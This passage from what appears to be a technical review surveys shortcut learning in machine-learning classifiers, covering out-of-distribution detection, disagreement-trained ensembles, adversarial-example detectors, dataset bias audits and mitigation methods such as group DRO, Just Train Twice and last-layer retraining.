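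To find out how well any feature-based alarm could work, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, although a real alarm would not have the unfamiliar ones in advance. Even with this advantage, and with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's error (1 minus the AUROC) stayed above 5% on a hard set of unfamiliar objects.

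Part of the remaining error came from irrelevant features, which add noise to the distance. Using only the most informative features raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best selection for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so nobody can choose the best features without knowing which kind of unfamiliar images the system will encounter.

Adding a category for "anything else" has the same problem. In one experiment, a network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its examples of anything else. It put bottles and cans in the third category but failed to do the same with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups. A related method trains the network to be uncertain about a large collection of extra pictures. This improved detection in most tests with new kinds of object, but lowered accuracy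 by more than 10% on familiar objects that looked different from those in training.

Generative models estimate how probable an input is, which seems closer to what an alarm needs, but Li and colleagues use a simple example to explain why this isn't enough. Familiar inputs are numbers centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones are centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar numbers gives −2 and 2 the same probability. But 2 is about 7 times as likely to be unfamiliar as familiar, whereas −2 is about 400 times as likely to be familiar. A model can't learn this difference from the familiar data alone, because it depends on how the unfamiliar numbers are distributed.

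Li and colleagues conclude that builders should first decide whether they want a system to flag a change or to cope with it. A scan from a new hospital may look different from the training scans, but a doctor wants a diagnosis rather than a warning about the scanner. Similarly, an alarm about a cow on a beach is useful if the classifier can't recognise the cow, but unnecessary if the classifier uses the cow's shape.

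### Models trained to disagree

Two models can serve as a check on each other if they rely on different cues. Ordinary ensembles seldom provide this check because their members tend to learn the same shortcut. Li and colleagues add that these members agree more closely as the training set grows, which makes their disagreement less useful as a warning sign.

Researchers have therefore trained models to disagree. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, start with one ordinary model and train a second to label the training pictures correctly while contradicting the first on a separate set of unlabelled pictures. For two labels, the penalty for agreeing on an unlabelled picture is

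−log(p₁q₂ + p₂q₁),

where p₁ and p₂ are the first model's probabilities for the two labels and q₁ and q₂ are the second model's. Suppose the first model gives "camel" 95% for a cow on sand. If the second does too, the penalty is 2.35. If it gives "cow" 95%, the penalty falls to 0.10. The second model can't contradict the first by using the background in the same way, since the background must still lead it to the correct labels in training. The animal's shape lets it satisfy both demands. The average of the two models' probabilities for the cow on sand is then 50%, a clear sign of conflict even though each model is 95% confident.

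Pagliardini and colleagues prove that training two models to disagree works in a simple case where two cues predict the label equally well and the unlabelled data contain them in new combinations. They also tested the method on handwritten digits whose colour always matched the label in training but was random in the test. An ordinary model got 12.3% right, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The better of the two disagreeing models got 90.2%.

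They also measured confidence by training ensembles of four networks on five CIFAR-10 categories and testing them on CIFAR-100 pictures of other things. Ordinary ensembles often gave a label more than 90% confidence, while the ensembles trained to disagree mostly stayed below 70%. The ensembles trained to disagree were slightly less accurate on familiar pictures (91.2% compared with 92%). This is good evidence that the method reduces overconfidence about unfamiliar objects, but less direct evidence about cue conflicts, because the test pictures didn't set a known shortcut against a core feature.

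*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses a single network with several final layers, called heads, that each produce their own labels. It trains the heads to be statistically independent on unlabelled pictures, so that one head's label gives no information about another's. With two labels, training the heads to disagree on every picture would be a poor goal, because one head could use the same cue as another and reverse the label.

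In one version of Waterbirds, every training picture had a background that matched the bird, so the background was a perfect cue. The better of two heads tested on this version had a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two. Selecting the better member of the ordinary ensemble in the same way raised its score only to 36.0%, which suggests that both members had learned the background.

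Lee and colleagues chose the better head by having a person check the true labels of the 16 pictures on which the heads disagreed most. The 82.4% is the accuracy of the chosen head. The comparison doesn't measure how reliably the heads' disagreement would expose a misleading cue in a single new picture.

When two models that rely on different cues disagree, a system can tell that the cues conflict but not which one is right. Suppose one model uses the 95% background cue and the other uses the 90% shape cue. On the training source, they disagree on about 14% of the photographs, and the background is right in 68% of those disagreements. If the background becomes uninformative, they disagree on about 50%, and the background is right in only 10% of those disagreements. A single disagreement looks the same in both sources. The system could notice the jump from 14% to 50% over a few dozen photographs,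 but by then it would already have handled many of them. A single disagreement is much stronger evidence when the cues never conflicted in training, as in this version of Waterbirds.

Both methods also need unlabelled pictures in which the cues conflict, and the choice of pictures matters. Pagliardini and colleagues repeated an experiment by Shah and colleagues in which a digit above each photograph revealed whether it showed a car or a truck. The better model got 73.3% of the test right when the unlabelled pictures showed cars and trucks under mismatched digits, but only 58.0% when they showed other things, such as frogs and cats. Guessing would give 50%. They explain that if the unlabelled pictures are easy to tell from the training pictures, a model can learn another shortcut instead of a new cue, by recognising which set a picture comes from and disagreeing only on the unlabelled set.

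### Lines, crops and prompts for illusions

A vision-language model can use something closer to a ruler. In the 2026 DataCV Challenge, entrants had to get such models to answer questions correctly about classic illusions, some of them altered so that the famous answer was false. The first task was based on VI-Probe, the test of reversed illusions described earlier. Entrants could change the pictures, instructions and tools, but they could not retrain the model or use programs that simply measured the picture and computed the answer.

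*Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the program that came second, 0.47% behind the winner. The program identifies the type of illusion from keywords in the question, such as "parallel" or "size", then changes the picture to weaken the misleading pattern. For two circles surrounded by other circles, it isolates the two targets, mirrors one and lays it over the other, so that a difference in size shows up as a ring. For columns that seem to lean, it adds straight reference lines. Claude Opus 4.6 then answers the question five times, using a prompt written for that type of illusion, and the program takes the majority answer.

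The system averaged 90.48% on the 630 pictures of the official test, with 98.57% on the original illusions and 82.38% on the altered ones. A model that always gives the famous answer would get 50%. An early version with simpler image changes and prompts averaged 56.67%, and one with better image changes reached 73.10%. The last step added the special prompts and the voting at the same time, so the official scores don't separate their effects. In preliminary tests on a small sample, five votes scored 3.4 points higher than one.

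The prompts may also explain why the altered pictures remained harder. For the Müller-Lyer lines, the model is told to answer "not equal" only if the difference is truly dramatic. This instruction favours the famous answer, "equal", and will cause errors when the difference is real but modest.

Zha and colleagues also compare their method with other prompts on what they describe as 63 pictures. Their system scored 98.41%, and the same model with no help scored 62.75%. A score of 98.41% is 62 out of 63, but 62.75% isn't possible with 63 pictures. It matches 32 out of 51, and the other methods' scores also match whole numbers out of 51. The two scores may therefore come from different sets of pictures, which makes the 36-point gap unreliable. The official scores don't have this problem.

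The system does not detect when a cue has become misleading. The developers knew that every question in the contest concerned an illusion, and they decided in advance which cues the model should not rely on for each type. In ordinary use, someone or something would first have to recognise that a picture needed this treatment. The program makes general image changes when a question matches none of its keywords, but the contest's standard questions always matched one.

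Wang and Wang left more of the checking to the model. They gave Gemini Flash models tools for drawing lines, cutting out parts of a picture and placing them side by side, along with advice on which tools suit each kind of question. The model could use the tools for up to ten rounds before answering. Wang and Wang report that accuracy was about the same on the test pictures as during development, including on some new arrangements, but they give no figures.

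Their most interesting observation comes from a task in which the model had to judge whether a line was curved. The model usually drew a straight reference line in the right place, and the marked picture clearly showed the other line curving away from it. Yet the model often answered that the line was straight. A tool can put the right evidence in the picture without changing the answer. By contrast, a person who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines can give the correct answer even though the lines still look unequal.

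With colours, the model tended to call two greys the same when a tool reported that they differed by one step out of 255. Wang and Wang count this as a failure to draw the right conclusion from the evidence. But they also found that image compression can shift a colour by several steps, so two originally identical patches may give different readings. Ignoring a one-step difference is therefore sensible unless the picture is exact. As with sight and touch, the size of the gap is informative only relative to the expected error.

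### Attackers who know about the alarm

A detector that catches accidental errors may fail when someone is trying to evade it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten methods from seven papers for detecting adversarial examples. An attacker who knew which method was in use could defeat any of them. Five gave no added protection, three gave a little, and two helped only with simple images such as handwritten digits.

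Testing a detector only against attackers who don't know about it can be misleading. One detector caught 98.5% of the adversarial digits made by such an attacker. When the attacker took the detector into account, every attack succeeded, and the changes to the digits were only about 10% larger on average. On CIFAR-10 photographs, detectors of this sort did badly even against an unaware attacker, rejecting 40% of the unaltered pictures in order to catch 70% of the attacks.

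Carlini and Wagner conclude that the properties researchers had used to recognise adversarial examples were specific to particular attacks. Each detector had in effect relied on a shortcut of its own, a pattern that was present in the attacks it was tested on but that an attacker could avoid producing.

Defeating ten methods doesn't prove that an eleventh would fail, but Tramèr (2021) gives a more general argument in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. He calls a detector robust at distance ε if it labels the original picture correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every version within ε of it. He proves that anyone with such a detector could build a classifier that labels every version within ε/2 correctly, without rejecting any.

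To prove this, suppose an attacker has moved a picture by at most ε/2 and the detector rejects the result. The classifier then searches all the pictures within ε/2 of the altered one for one that the detector accepts. It must find at least one, because the original is among them. Every picture in the search is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of the original, so the detector gives the correct label to any that it accepts, and the classifier can copy that label. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

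Researchers can use the theorem to check whether a claim about a detector is plausible. Suppose a paper claims that a detector has 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each colour value can change by up to 8/255. If that is true, a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 must also exist, but the best result at the time, without extra training data, was about 79%. Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. None of the papers had claimed such a breakthrough, and later tests broke many of these detectors completely.

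One objection is that the search would take far too long with a real network, so a practical detector could still be much easier to build than a practical classifier. Tramèr accepts that the construction is inefficient, but answers that nobody has found a way to turn extra computing time into robustness, and that growing evidence suggests the main limit is a shortage of training data. His classifier needs no more data than the detector. He also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε, again inefficiently. Among systems with proven robustness, the best detectors and classifiers match this relationship closely.

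Another reply is that a detector may still be useful against attackers who don't know about it. The 98.5% detection rate on digits supports this, but even in this easier case, six of the ten methods that Carlini and Wagner studied did much worse than their developers had believed.

Both results concern small, deliberate changes. A photograph of a cow on a beach differs greatly, pixel by pixel, from one of the same cow in a meadow, and nobody chose the beach to evade a detector. Tramèr's theorem therefore does not limit how well a system could detect accidental cue conflicts.

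## Can the reliance be found in advance and removed?

The checks in the last section apply to one input at a time, when the classifier is in use. Before then, developers can search the training data for shortcuts a classifier could learn, or test a trained classifier for shortcuts it has learned. If they find one, they can change the training to weaken the classifier's reliance on it.

### Ranking the attributes of a dataset

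*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a method from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration that examines a dataset before anyone trains a classifier on it. The study has since appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*, according to ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI*. For every recorded attribute, such as the patient's age or the year the picture was taken, G-AUDIT computes two numbers.

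The first is the attribute's utility, which is how much it reveals about the label:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A).

A is the attribute, Y is the label and H is uncertainty, measured here in bits. In the thousand photographs, cows and camels are equally common, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Knowing the background leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the animal, so the background's utility is 0.71. If the background agreed with the animal half the time, its utility would be 0. G-AUDIT also corrects the figure for chance.

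The other number is detectability, which is how well a network can recover the attribute from the input. The researchers train a network to predict the attribute and compare its predictions with the true values on examples it did not train on. An attribute is a risk only if it scores high on both measures. For example, a hospital name recorded in a spreadsheet can't become a shortcut if nothing in the X-ray reveals it.

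A network might recover an attribute indirectly, by recognising the disease. If malignant lesions are more common in older patients, a network that detects malignancy can partly predict age. Drenkow and colleagues therefore train separate networks on malignant and benign cases when the disease determines how the picture looks.

They applied the method to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, with "malignant" and "benign" as the labels.

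| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three riskiest attributes probably stand for the camera or the clinic, and none of them describes the patient. The researchers had resized every picture to the same dimensions, so a network could detect the original height only through some other trace in the image. Auditors who checked only age, sex and skin colour would have missed all three.

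Drenkow and colleagues estimated how much damage a utility as small as 0.05 could do. They added an artificial mark to the pictures, controlled how closely it followed the label, and trained classifiers on these pictures. They then tested the classifiers on pictures in which the mark always indicated the wrong label. At the utilities in the table, the AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because the mark was perfectly visible and its correlation with the label was completely reversed.

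The audit of hospital notes gave a similar result. The task was to detect stigmatising language about patients, and in two of its three versions clinical specialty had higher utility than race or sex. But the attributes overlapped, since all the obstetrics patients were women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. A classifier that relied on specialty could therefore still treat patients differently by race or sex.

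G-AUDIT can't distinguish a shortcut from a core feature, because both have high utility and detectability, so someone who knows the subject has to judge each attribute. It also can't rank an attribute that nobody recorded. For example, the skin audit's attributes did not include the ink marks around lesions mentioned earlier. A high score means only that a classifier could use the attribute, not that any classifier does.

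*Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier version for images only, addressed the last point with hundreds of trained models. It reports that the screening reliably identified nearly imperceptible artefacts that biased those models. But the researchers had inserted the artefacts themselves, so they knew which attributes to record.

*ShortKit-ML* instead examines the features that medical image networks compute, and compares twelve methods for detecting shortcuts. On artificial data with no shortcut, three of the twelve raised a false alarm, so requiring seven to agree removed the false alarms. But this rule would also miss weak shortcuts, because only five methods detected the smallest effect tested.

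### Testing whether a text classifier uses a cue

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) starts with the data and then moves to the model. Without needing a list of attributes, its program shows a language model unlabelled training examples and prompts it to write each recurring surface pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false. A pattern could be "the second sentence contains *never*".

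The program tests each pattern on the training data and keeps those that occur with a particular label more often than chance would explain, both in one part of the data and in a held-out part. It then looks at examples where the pattern is present but its usual label is wrong. A classifier that relies on the pattern should give that label too often on these examples.

The last step is an experiment in which a language model rewrites each example to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls, the pattern was influencing the prediction.

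On the MNLI sentence pairs, the program selected ten patterns, including word overlap and negation. BERT relied on nine of them, and RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining, relied on six. Neither relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, although it multiplied the odds of a contradiction by about ten. This suggests that a strong correlation in the data is a poor guide to what a model has learned.

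Film reviews served as a control. Words such as "terrible" predict a negative review because they express the opinion that the label records. The program found ten such patterns in each of two collections. It found enough examples to test thirteen of the twenty, and the classifier relied on none of those thirteen. This makes sense if the rewritten reviews expressed the same opinion in other words. However, the control used only one trained model per collection.

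The rediscovery of word overlap is limited evidence that the method works, because researchers have written about MNLI's shortcuts for years and the language model that proposed the patterns may have been trained on their work. The result on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not, is stronger evidence. Mentions of some groups of people occur more often in toxic comments, and the program found patterns for six of the eight groups in the standard test, missing only "male" and "female". A simpler search for single words found none of the eight.

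The program can't find a shortcut that is hard to write as a rule, such as a writing style. Its edits also don't always preserve the correct label, though 94 of the 100 accepted rewrites that people checked did. When several patterns occurred together, the program usually removed them all at once, so the measured effect of any one pattern may be too large.

### Naming a shortcut in sound

Sound recordings can't be searched for words as easily as text can. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, trained classifiers to recognise five kinds of sound. In one version of the training data, each kind was always accompanied by a particular second sound: applause with laughter, dogs with clocks, birds with wind, cars with men's speech, and liquids with women's speech.

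The check for reliance compared each classifier's performance with and without the second sound. Four of the five did significantly worse without it, while the dog classifier did about as well without the clock. The largest fall was for liquids, from 0.847 to 0.579 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, so this classifier had learned little besides the voices.

To test whether someone who didn't know the pairs could discover them, the researchers silenced short segments of each clip and noted when this changed the classifier's answer. Six audio-language models described the segments that mattered, and another language model listed the descriptions that recurred. The researchers kept the descriptions that at least three of the six models supported.

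The lists named laughter, men's speech and speaking. For birds and wind, the list contained "bird chirping" and "continuous sound" but didn't mention wind, so someone would have had to listen to the clips to recognise the shortcut. The list for the dogs correctly didn't include a clock. Some descriptions were wrong. The list for the applause classifier trained without laughter included "explosion", apparently a misidentification of the clapping. A developer who didn't already know the shortcuts would have to investigate such false leads too.

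### Giving the rare groups more weight

Once developers know the shortcut, they can make its exceptions count for more. In the thousand photographs, the 25 cows on sand contribute 2.5% of the average loss. The group-weighted training of Sagawa and colleagues, known as group DRO, instead minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

max over groups g of (average loss on the examples in g).

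While photographs of cows on sand have the highest loss, training can make progress only by reducing that loss. The method requires a group label for every training example, so someone has to label the background of every photograph as well as the animal.

The table gives worst-group accuracy on new pictures, for Waterbirds and for the task of telling blond hair from dark in CelebA.

| Limit on memorisation | Waterbirds, standard | Waterbirds, group-weighted | CelebA, standard | CelebA, group-weighted |
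|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Stopping training early | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With the usual settings, the method did not help on CelebA. A network that has memorised every training picture has almost no loss in any group, so there is no worst group left to improve. The method works when something prevents memorisation, and average accuracy then falls only slightly. On CelebA, it was 93.5% with the strong penalty, compared with 95.8% for standard training.

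*Just Train Twice*, by Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), avoids labelling every example. It trains an ordinary model briefly and collects the training examples it gets wrong. It then trains a second model on the same data with those examples repeated several times. If the first model uses only the background, its mistakes in the thousand photographs are exactly the 50 conflicts. Including each of them 19 times would give 950, as many as the photographs in which background and animal agree, so the background would no longer predict the label.

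Across four image and text tasks, the method raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. It closed 75% of the gap between standard and group-weighted training. Liu and colleagues still needed a small set of examples with group labels to decide how long to train the first model and how many times to repeat the examples it got wrong.

The method depends heavily on those decisions. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) points out that it can fail if the first model overfits, since a model that has memorised its training data makes no mistakes to collect. Ravuru and Srivastava could not use it on CivilComments because BERT got only about 3% of the comments wrong.

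### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer turns its features into scores. Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson proposed retraining only this layer of an ordinarily trained network, using a set of examples with equal numbers from each group. The method needs group labels only for that set. Its worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 70.1%.

Ravuru and Srivastava repeated this with groups defined by their program's patterns instead of by people, and BERT's worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%. The earlier layers had not changed, so they must already have contained the information that the new last layer used to do better on the rare groups. The original network had given that information too little weight. This is good evidence against the idea that gradient starvation always stops a network from learning the core feature, although BERT may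 have acquired the information in pretraining, before it saw the biased comments.

The method failed on MNLI, where retraining BERT's last layer lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points and did not make the model more robust. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that the patterns in that dataset are too entangled with the three labels for the last layer to separate them. The failure doesn't show that BERT lacked a core feature, because the feature may be present in a form that a single layer can't use.

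Thien Hang Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, trains the features on one part of the data and the final classifier on another, and reports that this consistently compares well with both group-weighted training and *Just Train Twice*. A plausible reason is that the final classifier learns from examples whose labels the network could not have memorised.

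### Modelling the whole input

The generative classifiers that Li and colleagues tested on Waterbirds choose the label with the highest p(x | y) × p(y), where p(x | y) is how probable the input is under that label and p(y) is how common the label is. To classify a picture, their program adds random noise and has a network remove it, once assuming the picture shows a landbird and once assuming it shows a waterbird. The program then chooses the label that gave the smaller error.

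A generative classifier has to keep learning after it has mastered the background, because it must also account for the pixels of the bird. It should therefore be less prone to gradient starvation. Li and colleagues measured how much each example contributed to training on CivilComments. In an ordinary model, the contributions of common examples quickly vanished, while in the generative one they stayed about as large as those of rare examples.

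A network that has to model the bird can still classify without using it. Li and colleagues studied this with linear discriminant analysis, an old generative method that weights each feature by how consistently it goes with the label. Suppose the core feature averages +1 or −1 depending on the label, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the shortcut agrees with the label 90% of the time. With unlimited data, a typical core feature adds 89 to the score and the shortcut adds 4.4, so the core feature decides every conflict. Amplifying the shortcut doesn't change this, because the method divides by each feature's variation.

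If the core feature's standard deviation is 0.6, its contribution falls to 5.6, which barely outweighs the shortcut, and the method misclassifies about 37% of the examples where the two conflict. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the method did worse in this case than an ordinary linear classifier on both common and rare examples. So its advantage depends on the core feature being more consistent than the shortcut, as the bird is in Waterbirds.

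Li and colleagues also reran the other methods without using any information about the shortcut, even to choose the settings. The table gives worst-group accuracy, except for Camelyon, a set of tissue slides, where it gives accuracy on slides from a hospital absent from the training data.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | Camelyon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 32.2% | 50.5% | 53.3% | 78.3% |
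| *Just Train Twice* | 32.9% | 42.1% | 55.6% | 65.8% |
| Last layer, balanced by label only | 31.6% | 68.9% | 58.1% | 78.3% |
| Generative classifier | 79.4% | 69.4% | 61.4% | 90.8% |

Without group labels, *Just Train Twice* barely improved results on Waterbirds and made them worse on CelebA. These results are not comparable with those of Sagawa and colleagues, because they started from networks pretrained on other photographs.

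The generative classifier also had some help from pretraining, since it worked on images compressed by a pretrained program. With a simple compression method fitted only to Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy fell from 79.4% to 61.7%. That is still nearly twice the result of standard training, so it kept most of its advantage. On Camelyon, the simple method did slightly better than the pretrained one.

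The main drawback is speed. To classify one Waterbirds picture, the program runs a 395-million-parameter network 200 times, while an ordinary ResNet-50 has 26 million parameters and runs once. Li and colleagues consider this much computation impractical at present. Ordinary accuracy can also fall. It was 79.8% on CivilComments, compared with 90.6% for standard training, though on Waterbirds it was eight points higher than standard training.

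### Adversarial training

Adversarial training needs no knowledge of any particular shortcut, only a limit on how far an attacker may change the input. It chooses the network's parameters θ to solve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where L is the loss, δ is the perturbation and E is the average over the training examples x with their labels y. For each batch, an attack such as PGD first searches for the perturbations that raise the loss most. The training step then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on those perturbed inputs. An attack of ten steps makes training roughly eleven times as slow.

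Adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy somewhat because the network stops using cues that work well when nobody interferes. Suppose a brittle cue is right 95% of the time and a robust one 90%, and an attacker can always reverse the brittle cue. A network with standard training uses the brittle cue and scores 95% on ordinary inputs but 0% under attack, while an adversarially trained network uses the robust cue and scores 90% on both. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, the drop in ordinary accuracy was similar, at a little over four points.

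Robust accuracy is still far below ordinary accuracy. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported 74% on CIFAR-10 when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8/255, about three points above the previous record. They predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% with larger networks and more data. The adversarially trained network that Crawford and colleagues tested in 2026, under the same limit, scored lower.

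A network can resist such attacks and still classify cows by the ground they stand on. Li and colleagues cite findings that robustness to attacks doesn't carry over to ordinary changes in the data.

### When another shortcut takes over

Group-weighted training, *Just Train Twice* and last-layer retraining all need training examples in which the shortcut fails. If the background had matched the animal in all thousand photographs, there would be no cows on sand to weight, repeat or balance. A generative classifier would do no better, since the background would be as consistent with the label as the animal is.

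Most of these methods also need someone to identify the shortcut. UNMASK can replace hand-made group labels on CivilComments, but only for patterns that a short piece of code can express.

Weighting the exceptions can also make a new shortcut useful. Suppose that 20 of the 25 cows on sand were photographed by one person, whose signature appears in the corner of those 20 pictures and no others. The signature is on 4% of the cow pictures, too few to matter much. If training repeats every exception 19 times to cancel the background cue, the signature is on 40% of them. The network can now learn that sand means "camel" unless there is a signature, and do well without using any feature of the animal.

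Zhiheng Li and colleagues (2023) tested for this kind of substitution in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. They built a set of car pictures in which both the background and a nearby object predicted the type of car. Reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut could increase its reliance on the other, even with methods designed to combat shortcuts. Waterbirds has only one planted shortcut, so a good score on it doesn't show whether a method would replace one shortcut with another.

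A correction can also go too far. One method that Ravuru and Srivastava tested on CivilComments gives a small model only the suspected cues and trains the main model on what those cues can't explain. They compared two lists of cues, one of insults and one of their program's patterns, which include mentions of groups of people. With the program's patterns, the main model was more accurate on harmless comments about each of the eight groups but less accurate on toxic ones. Its worst-group accuracy was 66.0%, compared with 69.3% with the insult list. Mentions of a group are a misleading cue in harmless comments, but apparently they had also been helping the model catch abuse.

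Changing the model sometimes helps more than any of these corrections. On the sentence pairs that McCoy and colleagues wrote to expose reliance on word overlap, where guessing would score 50%, BERT scored 52.4% with standard training and 65.0% with the best correction. RoBERTa scored 74.5% without any correction. But on CivilComments, RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy with standard training was 55.7%, three points below BERT's.
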